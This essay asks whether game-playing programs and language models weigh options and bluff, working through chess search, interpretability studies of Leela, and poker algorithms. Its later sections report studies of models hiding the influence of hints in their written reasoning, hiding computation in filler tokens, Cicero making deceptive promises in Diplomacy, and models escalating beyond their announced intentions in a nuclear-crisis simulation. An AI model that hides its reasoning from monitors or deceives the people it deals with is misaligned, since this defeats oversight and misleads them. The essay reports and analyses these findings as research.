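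Searle's theory allows for thoughts that a player doesn't notice. He supposed that Kasparov had many unconscious thoughts during the match, and on his theory they were about chess because Kasparov could in principle have become aware of them. The theory also implies that if Deep Blue or Othello-GPT can't be conscious of anything, nothing inside it is about chess or Othello, except as people interpret it.

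Blindsight is a difficult case for this theory. A state in the patient's brain guides her guesses about where an object is, and that state seems to be about the object's position even though she can't become aware of the state. Searle could say that only her injury prevents this, and that the state is still of a kind that can be conscious. But then the state is about the object because of what would happen in an undamaged brain, which seems a roundabout way to explain why her guesses are right.

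Dretske's more direct explanation is that a state represents something if it indicates that thing and has come to control behaviour because it indicates it. The blindsight patient's state meets this condition, and on a natural reading so do the states in Othello-GPT that track the discs. Training kept those states because they helped the network predict legal moves. They can represent the discs in this sense whether or not the network is aware of anything.

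Dennett thought even this made meaning too definite. He described a drinks machine that accepts American quarters and can't distinguish them from a Panamanian coin of the same size and weight. In New York, accepting the Panamanian coin is a mistake. If the owner moves the machine to Panama to collect those coins, the internal state it enters when it accepts a coin now stands for the Panamanian coin, and accepting a quarter is the mistake. Dennett believed that human thoughts also get their meaning from how people and evolution have used them, and that there is no further fact about what they really mean.

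Searle's remark about dance steps can't settle this disagreement, because brains are similar in this respect. A nerve impulse in Kasparov's head could, by itself, just as well belong to recognising a face or moving a finger. It relates to a knight only because of its connections with other impulses, with his eyes and hands, and with his years of play. Searle has to say that consciousness adds the meaning these connections lack. His objection to Deep Blue then depends on whether the machine is conscious, which we can't determine from its symbols alone.

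## Is searching through moves a way of weighing options?

People who deny that machines think strategically also deny that machines weigh options. This seems an odd complaint to make about search programs, which spend all their time comparing possible moves. To judge whether they are weighing options, we need to know how they make these comparisons. We also need to know how people choose their moves, because a standard that good human players often fail can't be a requirement for strategic thought.

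### Assuming the best reply

Deep Blue and most other chess programs of its time used a method called minimax. Suppose White can play move A or move B, and Black has two possible replies to each. The program scores the four resulting positions from White's point of view, counting a pawn as 1.

| White's move | One reply | The other reply | Value if Black replies well |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | −5 | −5 |
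| B | +1 | +2 | +1 |

White would most like the position worth +3, but Black decides whether it comes about. If White plays A, a sensible opponent will choose the reply that leaves White 5 points down, as if White had lost a rook. If White plays B, Black can do no better than leave White a pawn ahead. The program therefore plays B. In symbols:

max(min(3, −5), min(1, 2)) = max(−5, 1) = 1

To look further ahead, the program scores the positions at the end of each line and works backwards, taking the lowest score on Black's turns and the highest on White's. A method called alpha-beta pruning lets it skip some positions. If it has already scored B at +1 and then finds the reply to A that leaves White at −5, it can drop A without examining Black's other reply, because A can no longer turn out better than B.

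Badea and Artus borrow the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle's idea that principles of strategy presuppose the rules of a game but can't be derived from them. They say nobody could have deduced from the rules of chess that someone would invent the Sicilian Defence. That is true of the invention, but the rules do determine the result of every line of play, so a program with unlimited time could work out from them alone whether the Sicilian Defence loses. Real programs have to stop early, and the rules don't specify how to score an unfinished game.

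### Search guided by a network

AlphaZero and its successors search differently. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes the method as Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine modelled on AlphaZero, uses it. Leela's neural network takes in a position, estimates how the game will end, and gives each legal move a probability, which serves as a first guess about which moves are worth examining.

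The search then visits possible future positions one at a time, and each visit updates the average result for the moves that led there. In a simplified version of AlphaZero's formula, the program next explores the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

where *Q* is the move's average result so far (from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win), *P* is the network's first guess, *n* is the number of visits to that move, and *N* is the number of visits to all the moves together. Suppose the network gave A a probability of 0.7 and B only 0.3. After 16 visits, A has had 12 with an average of −0.1, and B has had 4 with an average of 0.2. A's total is −0.1 + 0.7 × 4/13, or about 0.12. B's is 0.2 + 0.3 × 4/5, or 0.44, so the search turns to B. A favourable first guess gets a move examined early, but can't save it if the results are bad.

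At Black's turns, the same formula steers the search towards replies that are good for Black. If Black can refute move A, the search keeps returning to the refutation and A's average score falls. When time runs out, the engine plays the move with the most visits.

### The argument that this is weighing

Both kinds of search represent alternatives and compare them by their consequences, and the comparison causes the choice. If the −5 in the table were +4, A would be worth +3 and the program would play A instead. A person who picked B because A loses a rook, and would otherwise have picked A, has weighed two options in any ordinary sense of the phrase.

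The philosopher Marta Halina made a more developed argument of this kind in "Insightful Artificial Intelligence" (2021), which asks whether AlphaGo solves problems creatively by the standards that comparative psychologists apply to animals. One of these standards is mental scenario building, in which an animal tries out actions in its head before acting. Halina argues that AlphaGo's tree search is a form of this. The program uses a model of how Go works to generate sequences of moves that nobody has played, and chooses a move based on how they turn out. The version that beat Lee Sedol played some of these imagined games through to the end. Halina doesn't think AlphaGo meets the whole standard for creativity, because it can't apply what it has learned outside Go, but a player doesn't need that ability to compare two Go moves.

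The evidence of weighing options is often better for a machine than for an animal. In 2007 Adam Johnson and David Redish recorded brain cells in rats that had paused at a fork in a maze. While the rat stayed where it was, cells that normally fire when it is further along the maze fired in sequence, first for one arm and then for the other. Many people would say that the rat was considering where to go. AlphaGo builds possible sequences of moves explicitly, so nobody has to infer them from a recording.

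### Numbers that nobody minds

In The New York Review of Books, Searle called Deep Blue's method "that simple and that mechanical". A critic who shares his view would say that −5 is not a reason for the machine to avoid move A. A chess player who sees that a move loses a rook dislikes the prospect and can explain why rooks matter, whereas the program only has one number that is lower than another. If an engineer reversed the sign of every score, the program would search just as thoroughly for moves that lose its pieces.

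Reversing a chess program's scores changes its goal, but the program still compares moves in the same way. People who play losing chess, a variant in which the first player to get rid of all their pieces wins, likewise weigh their moves as carefully as other players do. Weighing options can't require being able to explain the scores either. A beginner who has been taught that a rook is worth five and a bishop three may refuse to trade a rook for a bishop without knowing where those numbers come from.

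A search program's choice of move depends on positions that don't exist yet and mostly never will. This distinguishes it from kitchen scales, which critics could cite as something that compares without considering anything. Scales compare flour with a brass weight, but they respond only to what is already in the pans.

The program also feels no pleasure at the prospect of a better position, but this counts against its weighing options only if choosing a move for its effects requires conscious experience. The phenomenologists' complaint about machine players depends on the same assumption.

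### How many moves does a grandmaster look at?

Critics also point out that people don't play chess by examining every possible move. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed positions to players of different strengths, including the world champions Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe, and asked them to think aloud while choosing a move. He found that the grandmasters looked at few first moves and did not search much further ahead than good club players, but the moves they looked at were better. They also returned to the same line several times, going a little deeper each time.

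The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, used this research against the AI of his day. He examined a record of a player thinking aloud, in which the player first notices that an enemy rook is undefended and then works through ways to attack it. Dreyfus called the first stage "zeroing in" and the second "counting out". He thought zeroing in was a different kind of process, in which the whole board draws a player's attention to one part of it. He compared it to the way the front of a familiar house looks thicker than a façade because we are dimly aware of the rooms behind.

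As evidence that the two processes differ, Dreyfus cited MacHack, a 1960s chess program that once spent fifteen minutes of a tournament game considering 26,000 alternatives. A person can consider 100, or perhaps 200. Someone might answer that people count out thousands of moves unconsciously. Dreyfus asked why, if this unconscious counting is so fast and accurate, players don't let it run until the best move comes to mind. If it is inaccurate, he couldn't see what they would gain by switching to a slow, conscious version. He admitted that this was not conclusive, but thought it put the burden of proof on the other side.

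Dreyfus wrongly thought that programs couldn't get past the explosion of possibilities without a global awareness of the board. Deep Blue beat Kasparov mainly by counting out moves on a scale Dreyfus hadn't imagined. His account of how people play has held up better, and now describes some machines quite well. Leela's network processes the whole board at once and selects a few moves, and the search then counts out from those. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, roughly a thousandth as many as the strongest conventional program of the time. This is still far more than any person could manage, but the contrast between human insight and mechanical enumeration no longer separates people from machines.

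Later research has also given search a larger part in human skill than de Groot did. Guillermo Campitelli and Fernand Gobet found in 2004 that stronger chess players search more and deeper when the position calls for it. In a 2023 study in *Nature*, Bas van Opheusden and colleagues used a larger version of noughts and crosses, in which players need four in a row, and found that people planned further ahead as they gained experience. In any case, a player who seriously considers only two moves and picks one has weighed her options, and examining 26,000 alternatives didn't make MacHack's search any less of a comparison.

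### Ryle's regress

Ryle gave a general reason not to look for an act of weighing behind every clever move. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he argued that a person who acts intelligently is "doing one thing and not two", rather than first considering what to do and then doing it. People can consider well or badly, as when a chess player wastes ten minutes on a move that obviously loses. If every intelligent act needed an earlier act of considering, then considering intelligently would need one too, and so on without end, and nobody could ever start. So some intelligent acts need no prior considering.

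The argument has the same structure as Wittgenstein's about interpreting rules, and a similar limit. It shows that not all intelligence can depend on deliberation, but strategic thought still might.

Fast chess makes that hard to believe. In the 1980s, Dreyfus and his brother Stuart had the international master Julio Kaplan play a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard about once a second. Kaplan more than held his own. In 2004, the psychologist Bruce Burns found that results in blitz, where players have five minutes for the whole game, accounted for up to 81 per cent of the variation in players' overall ratings. Search must matter for some of the rest, and blitz players also have time to search a little. But much of a strong player's skill evidently works without comparing moves step by step.

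If strategic thought required explicit weighing, Kaplan was not thinking strategically while he beat a master, and neither are most grandmasters when they recognise the right move at sight. One could say that they weighed the options earlier, as with memorised openings. This is plausible, but it applies to Leela too. In training, the engine plays against itself, and its network learns to match the share of search visits that each move received. Its first guesses therefore come from earlier comparisons, as a grandmaster's may.

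### Strong chess without a search tree

A network can also play without searching. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took ten million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish, the strongest conventional engine, estimate the player's chances of winning after each legal move in every position. They gave Stockfish a twentieth of a second per move, collected about 15 billion estimates, and trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict them.

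In play, the network scores each legal move once and the program picks the move with the highest score. It never generates the opponent's reply. The program reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level there, but only 2299 against other programs. It also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles. Memorisation can't explain that result, because only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions were in the training data.

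This player compares its options, about thirty in a typical position, without working out step by step what each would lead to, though weighing usually involves both. Stockfish had worked out the consequences of moves in other positions, and the network learned from those results to estimate the outcome. Search still helps a great deal. In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran among engines, Leela's move-choosing network was rated 2292 on its own and 2858 with 400 steps of tree search, a gap large enough for the version with search to win almost every game.

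### Looking ahead inside a network

A network might still look ahead internally without external search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Leela's network with its tree search switched off. The network keeps a separate set of internal values for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine which squares matter to a decision.

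In one of their puzzles, White wins by moving a knight to g6. A black pawn has to capture it, and then a white rook moves to h4, giving checkmate. Nothing happens on h4 until White's second move, so the network's values for that square should matter a lot to its choice of the knight move if it looked ahead, and hardly at all if it chose the move only because such moves often look good.

To find out, Jenner and colleagues slightly altered each puzzle, for instance by removing one piece, so that the winning move no longer worked. They chose alterations that a weaker network barely responded to, so that superficial features of the position were unlikely to reveal the difference. They ran Leela's network on the altered puzzle, copied its values for a single square into a run on the original, and measured the change in the probability of the correct move. Copying the square of the player's move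 after next (h4 in the example) reduced the odds of the correct move by enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Copying the most influential unrelated square would have lowered it only to about 37 per cent.

They also found a component that often carries information from the later square back to the earlier one, such as from h4 to g6. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting just one number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind, was enough to cut a 50 per cent chance to 18 per cent or less. A simple probe could read the player's second move from the network's values with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a network with random weights.

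Jenner and colleagues picked puzzles that favoured look-ahead. They kept 22,500 of 900,000, choosing ones that Leela's network could solve and a weaker network couldn't. They also traced only one line of play in each puzzle, so they did not show that the network compares alternatives.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, went further on both points. He found traces of moves up to the seventh in a sequence, counting both players' moves, though the last ones were faint. He also examined 609 puzzles with two roughly equal solutions, to which the network gave about the same probability. Interfering with the square for the later move in one solution often made the network more likely to start the other. So the prospects of one line affect whether the network chooses another, as we would expect if it were comparing them. Cruz concedes that he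 can't tell whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

His doubt may not have a clear answer. The network recognises certain patterns among future moves and handles them in much the same way whether they come early or late in a line. If a pattern consists of moves that haven't been played, and recognising it leads the network to prefer the first of those moves, then matching the pattern differs fairly little from planning.

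### The right move, found and discarded

A network that looks ahead may not act on what it finds. Leela's network processes a position in 15 layers, and Sandmann and colleagues worked out which move it would choose if it stopped after each one. In thousands of puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles, the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not at the final one. About 87 per cent of these puzzles involve a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced the winning move with a quiet one.

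Sandmann and colleagues repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on 8,648 puzzles the network had forgotten. The look-ahead worked much as it does in solved puzzles, but the late layers favoured safe moves. When the researchers pushed the network's values away from one of these safety preferences, it solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. The same adjustment made it fail some puzzles it had previously solved.

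In 97 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the network's own estimate of the result was higher after the correct move than after the one it chose. This counts against the defence that it was cautiously weighing a risky line against a safe one. Human players also sometimes see a queen sacrifice, find nothing wrong with it, and play a safer move instead. They have weighed the options but failed to act on the result. Researchers who find look-ahead inside the network therefore still have to check, position by position, whether the look-ahead decided the move. With enough external search, the full Leela engine recovers the forgotten solutions.

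Another limit appears when the game becomes unfamiliar. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network the same size as Ruoss and colleagues' largest to predict Stockfish's preferred move directly. They removed every position of certain kinds from its training data, such as those with three white queens, which can arise only through pawn promotion. They tested it on these positions, on shuffled starting positions, and on boards with up to fifteen white knights.

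The network still made legal moves in about 97 per cent of the positions with extra pieces and about 90 per cent of those with the crowds of knights. The quality of its moves fell more. It agreed with Stockfish's first choice in 56 per cent of ordinary positions, 30 per cent of those with extra pieces and 2 per cent of those with the knights, although with so many knights several other moves may also have been winning. It also played Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start, less well than engines that search. In unfamiliar positions like these, a search program could not use its opening book and its scores would be less accurate, but it could still work out what follows from each move.

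### Options written out in words

Many language models write out their options before choosing, which seems to be the plainest case of weighing. A model might write that taking the pawn loses the queen, that retreating keeps everything safe, and that it will therefore retreat. This reads just like a person's deliberation, but a model trained on many human explanations could write it regardless of what had settled its choice.

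In "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They asked a model each multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably caused the switch, and an honest account of its reasoning should have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. In the rest, the models wrote an argument for the new answer as if the hint had played no part.

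Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found a related fault in 2025 without planting any hints. They asked models whether one thing was larger or later than another, then asked the question the other way round. Some models answered yes both times and supported each answer with a plausible comparison. GPT-4o mini did this on 13 per cent of question pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did it on 0.04 per cent when it reasoned at length first.

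The models in these tests are now old, and the hints made the questions easy. A model can copy an answer from a hint without reasoning in writing. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore distinguished in July 2025 between written reasoning that rationalises an answer and written reasoning that computes it. When they made tasks hard enough for models to need the writing, the models had great difficulty hiding what they were doing. The research organisation METR reported a similar result the next month, after repeating the hint experiment with hints that took work to decode. Models that used these hints nearly always wrote out the decoding.

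The reason is that a language model has a fixed number of layers to compute each word, which limits what it can work out before it must write something. Whatever it writes becomes part of its input. Once the model has written that move A loses a rook to the best reply, it can use that result while it examines move B, as a person doing long division uses the figures on the page. However, the text doesn't always have to record the intermediate results. Jacob Pfau and colleagues showed in 2024 that a small model could learn to solve certain problems by writing a row of meaningless dots, which allowed it to do more computation without recording any steps a reader could follow.

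Researchers therefore have to test whether a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer. A 2023 study by Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted a mistake, and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly from task to task. In chess, one could change "taking the pawn loses the queen" to "taking the pawn wins a rook" and let the model continue. If it then took the pawn, the sentence would have helped determine its move. If it still retreated, something else would have determined the move, perhaps a look-ahead like the one in Leela's network or a pattern learned from human games.

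People's explanations need the same caution. In a study that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers examined four identical pairs of stockings and chose the best. They favoured the pair on the far right by almost four to one, yet none mentioned its position when asked for their reasons. They had compared the options and were still wrong about what decided their choice.

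## What does it take to bluff and to guess a bluff?

The last condition in the argument against machines is that a player can guess what an opponent is hiding and so suspect a bluff. Chess can test whether a player weighs her options, but testing this condition requires a game such as poker.

"Bluff" can mean two things. A player makes a betting bluff when she bets a weak hand as though it were strong. She makes a belief bluff when she does this to make her opponent believe the hand is strong. Only a belief bluff requires her to think about what her opponent believes. She can make betting bluffs by following a rule she has read, such as betting her worst hand one time in three, and rolling a die to decide when.

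The philosopher Jonathan Ellis, in *Thinking about Thinking about Thinking about Thinking (about Poker)*, has belief bluffs in mind when he describes poker as an attempt to put false thoughts into other people's minds. His main example is a hand from a 2004 tournament in which Freddy Deeb bet $65,000 against Daniel Negreanu, who had much weaker cards. Negreanu raised by $100,000, a small amount compared with the money already on the table, and Deeb folded. Negreanu's earlier bets were consistent with a flush or a full house. He also knew that Deeb was wary of small raises, because players with very strong hands use them to tempt others into calling. An opponent without that wariness might have called. Ellis relies on an analysis by the player Dan Harrington, so his account of Negreanu's thoughts is partly guesswork too.

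### A bluff that follows from the payoffs

In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, the American mathematician Harold Kuhn described a game small enough to solve completely. The pack has three cards, a jack, a queen and a king (Kuhn numbered them 1 to 3). Two players each put in one chip and draw a card. The first player can bet another chip or pass. If she bets, the second player can call by adding a chip, or fold and lose what he has put in. If she passes, he can bet or pass, and if he bets, she has to call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

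A first player with a jack will lose any comparison of cards, so she can win only if her opponent folds a queen. In Kuhn's solution, she bets with a king three times as often as with a jack. She might, for example, bet every king and one jack in three. A second player who holds the queen and faces a bet knows that she has one of the other two cards. Three out of four such bets come from a king and one comes from a jack. If he calls, he risks one chip to win the three already in the pot, so compared with folding he gains on average

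¼ × 3 − ¾ × 1 = 0

He does equally well by calling or folding, but he can't always do the same thing. If he always folded queens, she would profit by betting every jack. In the solution, he calls with one queen in three and with every king. Her jack meets a queen half the time and a king half the time, so her bluff works in ½ × ⅔ = ⅓ of cases and wins the two chips in the pot. In the other cases it costs her an extra chip. Compared with passing, she gains

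⅓ × 2 − ⅔ × 1 = 0

Neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Both are mixed strategies, meaning that the players choose between actions at random with fixed probabilities. The first player loses an eighteenth of a chip per hand on average, however well she plays. She can avoid bluffing if she also always passes at first with a king, but the second player must still bluff a third of the time when holding a jack after she passes.

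Kuhn observed that people generally thought mathematics could not analyze poker because of psychological features such as bluffing. He defined bluffing as betting with the lowest card, the jack, and he found that how often a player should bluff depends on the stakes. If the bet is more than twice the opening payment, nobody should bluff. With an opening payment of one chip, a player who bets with a jack wins two chips half the time and loses more than two the other half, even if an opponent with a queen always folds.

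The player with the queen can also suspect a bluff without reading anyone's face. He puts the probability of a bluff at one in four, which is correct if his opponent plays the equilibrium strategy. Facebook, which helped to develop the poker program Pluribus, notes that the value of a poker bet depends on how often the player makes it with other cards, whereas a good chess move is good however often a player makes it.

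### Learning to bluff from regret

A program can find these frequencies by playing against itself. In 2007 Martin Zinkevich and colleagues at the University of Alberta published a method for this called counterfactual regret minimisation.

The program keeps an entry for every situation a player could face, described by what that player can see, which is her own card and the bets so far. At first it chooses at random. After each round of play, it works out what each available action would have earned on average against the other side's current strategy, and subtracts what its own current strategy earns. The difference is the "regret" for that action, which the program adds to a running total. In the next round it chooses actions in proportion to their totals, leaving out any action whose total is below zero.

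Suppose the first player bets half her jacks, while the second player folds every queen and calls with every king. Passing with a jack loses her one chip. Betting wins one chip from a queen and loses two to a king, so it loses half a chip on average. Her current mixture loses three quarters of a chip on average, so her regret is +¼ for betting and −¼ for passing. If she has no regret from earlier rounds, she bets every jack in the next round.

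The other side now loses too much by folding queens, so its regret for not calling builds up. Once it calls with queens often enough, betting with a jack loses more than passing, and the first player bluffs less. The two strategies keep adjusting to each other, but their averages over all the rounds approach an equilibrium. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that this happens in every two-player game in which one side wins what the other loses. The method is called "counterfactual" because it weights each regret by how likely the situation would be if the player had been trying to reach it.

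The program ends up betting jacks at about the right rate, although its instructions contain nothing about deceiving anyone. Bluffing bets appear because they earn chips, much as a population in the hawk-dove game reaches a stable mix of strategies without any animal working it out.

### Libratus and Pluribus

In no-limit Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards, shares up to five public ones with the other players, and can bet any amount up to everything she has. The game has far too many situations for a simple table of regrets. In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm present Libratus as the first program to beat top professionals at the two-player version. Libratus computed a rough strategy for the whole game in advance, then worked out a finer one during a hand for the part still to be played.

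In January 2017 Libratus played four leading specialists over 20 days and 120,000 hands. It won by 14.7 big blinds per hundred hands (a big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that start each hand). According to Communications of the ACM, the professionals mainly tried to find weaknesses in its strategy, but other algorithms repaired those weaknesses as the match went on. Libratus used the humans' bets to find where its own strategy needed work, not to build a picture of each player's character.

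Pluribus followed in 2019 and played six-player poker. Carnegie Mellon University describes two experiments. In one, the professionals Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of the program. In the other, one copy played 10,000 hands against five humans at a time, drawn from 13 professionals who had each won more than a million dollars. Pluribus won by about 3 big blinds per hundred hands in the first experiment and about 5 in the second. In a video caption, the university also describes Pluribus winning with a "massive bluff".

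The blog post *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2023), named after the scientific paper on Pluribus, describes how the program trained without professional players. Pluribus started with random strategies, simulated hands between copies of itself and revised one player's strategy at a time. In the paper, Brown and Sandholm say that Pluribus plays a fixed strategy and doesn't adapt to the habits it could observe in its opponents.

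Pluribus estimates the other players' cards by updating, after each bet, a probability for every pair a player might hold. In doing so, it assumes that everyone plays according to strategies it has computed itself. Two people who make the same bets in the same situation therefore get the same estimate, even if one bluffs constantly and the other never does.

Pluribus also works out what it would do with every hand it could be holding, so that its bets don't give away its actual hand. To do this, it calculates how likely each possible hand would seem to someone who had seen its bets and knew its strategy. This comes surprisingly close to representing a belief, but the belief is the one an ideal observer ought to have, and Pluribus has no record of what Elias or Ferguson actually believed.

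### Playing the equilibrium or playing the person

In *Is there a perfect system for winning at poker?*, the philosopher of science Robert Northcott invents an opponent called Stupidus, who always raises the maximum at first and then folds if anyone calls. The best reply is to call him every time. A player who sticks to the equilibrium strategy will often fold instead, and Northcott thinks she might even lose to him.

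A player who follows an equilibrium strategy might lose at a table with several players, where the strategy doesn't guarantee a good result. With only two players, she can't lose on average if they take turns to go first, but she can still miss a lot of winnings. Suppose a player similar to Stupidus goes first in Kuhn's game and bets every card. If the second player keeps to the equilibrium strategy, he wins an average of a ninth of a chip per hand, twice what he would win against good play. If he notices this and calls with every queen, he wins a third of a chip.

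To win that much, he needs an opponent model, a representation of what a particular opponent is likely to hold, believe or do. He also takes a risk, because if she starts betting only her kings, his calls with queens will lose every time. Brown and Sandholm give this risk as a reason for Pluribus's fixed strategy, noting that a player who departs from equilibrium to exploit someone becomes exploitable in turn. They add that existing methods needed more hands than people do to learn an opponent's habits.

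Programs have modelled opponents in simpler games for decades. In rock, paper, scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose at random, which neither wins nor loses on average. Dan Egnor's program Iocaine Powder won a 1999 tournament for such programs by looking for patterns in its opponent's choices. It also allowed for the opponent predicting its moves. If it expected rock, it could play paper, or it could play rock in case the opponent foresaw paper and played scissors, and so on. It kept a score for each level of second-guessing and used whichever had been working best.

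### Dennett's ladder

Iocaine Powder's levels are only a few fixed substitutions of one move for another, although the program seems to think about what its opponent thinks. Dennett, who introduced the intentional stance, also proposed sorting such cases by how many mental states are nested inside one another.

A creature with no beliefs or desires is at the bottom of the ladder. A first-order creature has beliefs and desires, but none about anyone's mind. A poker player who just wants you to fold is at this level. If she wants you to believe that she holds a king, she has a second-order desire and is making a belief bluff. To catch the bluff, you need the third-order belief that she wants you to believe that she holds a king. By this count, recognising a belief bluff takes one more step than making one. The ladder has no top, but Ellis thinks that even the best poker players seldom go beyond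 the fourth order. He says Negreanu's skill lay in combining several fairly simple thoughts about Deeb.

In *Brainstorms*, Dennett discusses a dog who wants her owner's armchair. She scratches at the front door as if to go out, and when he gets up to open it, she runs back and takes the chair. She may have wanted him to believe that she needed to go out. But scratching had always made him get up, so she could have learned the trick without any idea of what he believed.

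Repeating the observation wouldn't settle the matter, because habit explains a trick more easily the more often it has worked. Dennett therefore recommends arranging new situations in which a creature that keeps track of beliefs would act differently from one that has only learned a trick. Suppose the dog can see that her owner has just watched someone nail the door shut. If the dog still scratches at it, she probably has only a trick. If she runs to the window and barks at an empty street, which she has never done before, a belief bluff becomes more plausible.

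Animal signals show why the test is useful. A mantis shrimp that has just moulted is too soft to fight, but it may still threaten an intruder and often drives it away. This is the same kind of bluff as in betting, but it doesn't require the shrimp to have beliefs about what the intruder believes. The piping plover, a small shore bird, flutters along the ground as if it had a broken wing, which leads predators away from its nest. The ethologist Carolyn Ristau reported in 1991 that plovers watched the intruder while they did this and tended to try again if it didn't follow. A blind reflex is therefore unlikely, but a first-order desire for the intruder to follow is enough to explain what Ristau saw.

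Pluribus would fail a version of the test in which its opponent has seen its cards in a mirror. A person who found this out would stop bluffing, but Pluribus would keep bluffing at its usual rate because it receives only the cards and the bets. A programmer could add a signal for exposed cards, but that would handle only this case, like teaching the dog not to scratch at nailed doors.

### Cicero's messages

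Cicero, which Meta researchers presented in *Science* in November 2022, predicts what particular players will do. It plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate in private and then reveal their moves all at once, so each depends on promises that the others can break. In 40 online games against 82 people, Cicero scored more than twice the average of the human players and finished in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game.

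Cicero combined a language model with a planning program. From the board and its conversations with each player, it predicted the moves everyone was likely to make. It then adjusted these predictions by assuming that people try to do well but still play roughly as people usually do. It chose its own moves based on the predictions, and the language model wrote messages based on that plan. Before sending a message, Cicero calculated how the other players might move after reading it, and it rejected messages likely to spoil its plan.

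A program has much of what a belief bluff needs if it chooses its words partly for their effect on what a particular listener will do. Meta's researchers meant Cicero to be largely honest and trained it to write messages that matched its planned moves. But in 2024 Peter Park and colleagues collected examples of what they considered deception. In one, Cicero was playing France and had agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England that it would help defend the North Sea, and when England seemed convinced, Cicero told Germany that they could go ahead.

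A human player who did this would be making a belief bluff, but Cicero might have produced the same messages for another reason. Its language model had learned from records of human games, where players often make false promises. Its planning program also predicted moves directly from messages, without separately recording what England believed. Dennett might answer that a belief is just whatever makes such predictions come out right. By his own test, though, it would matter what Cicero did if it learned that Germany had secretly shown England the messages between Germany and Cicero. The promise to England would then be useless, and a player who understood why would stop making it.

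Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues studied two dozen further games in 2024 and concluded that Cicero won mainly through better tactics rather than by fooling people. Humans were still better at deceiving and persuading.

### Language models at the poker table

A language model that can talk about beliefs may not use them when it plays poker. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had various models each play 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, their own company's program, which plays close to equilibrium. The models got a written description of each hand and had no tools, and the researchers adjusted the results for luck.

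| Player | Big blinds lost per hundred hands |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, most reasoning | 16.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.8 |
| A program that folds whenever it can | 64.6 |
| GPT-4 | 136.2 |
| A program that always bets everything | 380.6 |

Strong professionals typically win about 5 big blinds per hundred hands against their usual opponents, so even the best of these models lost heavily. Provost and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 misread its own cards in about 2 per cent of hands, for example by treating cards of different suits as the same suit. They also thought the models considered only the cards in front of them, not the other hands they or their opponent might have in the same position. The models varied their actions much less than the equilibrium program did. In one common situation early in a hand, GPT-5.3 raised again only with the very best cards, so an alert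 opponent would have known to fold.

GTO Wizard AI was not alert in this way, because it doesn't adjust to individual opponents. Provost and colleagues point out that their test therefore misses a class of mistakes. Someone who always plays rock against an opponent who chooses at random loses nothing by being predictable. For the same reason, the test can't reveal a talent for belief bluffs. Negreanu used Deeb's suspicion of small raises against him, but he could not have done the same to GTO Wizard AI, because its play doesn't depend on who is raising. Newer models may well play better, but a higher score against this opponent still wouldn't show whether they were thinking about its beliefs.

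### Lying in Werewolf

Kaggle's Game Arena, a public platform on which AI models compete, added poker and Werewolf in February 2026. In Werewolf, some players are secretly werewolves, and the villagers try to identify them through discussion and voting. A werewolf can usually win only by making the villagers falsely believe that she is innocent. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, reports that the models play entirely in ordinary language and take both roles, so the game tests how well they deceive and how well they detect deception.

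Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places when the game was launched. Kelly, a product manager at Google DeepMind, which makes both models, says that they noticed when a player's votes didn't fit the player's claims, and used this to win over their teammates. Noticing such a mismatch is a good way to catch a liar, but it can be done by comparing two lists. A high rating doesn't show how much of a model's success came from tracking what the other players believed. A werewolf could survive because the villagers reasoned badly, or because it had learned from human games what innocent players tend to say.

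### Threats in a simulated nuclear crisis

Kenneth Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, recorded both what models announced and what they did. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and its rival, predicted the rival's next action, announced what it intended to do, and then chose what it would really do. Its options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne assigned the options values from −95 to 1,000 but didn't show these values to the models.

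Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time when it chose low levels of escalation. At the middle levels, it went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time. Payne interprets this as a deliberate strategy of building trust and then exploiting it. The models also predicted each other fairly well in games without a deadline. Claude's forecasts were off by an average of 85 points and Gemini's by 149.

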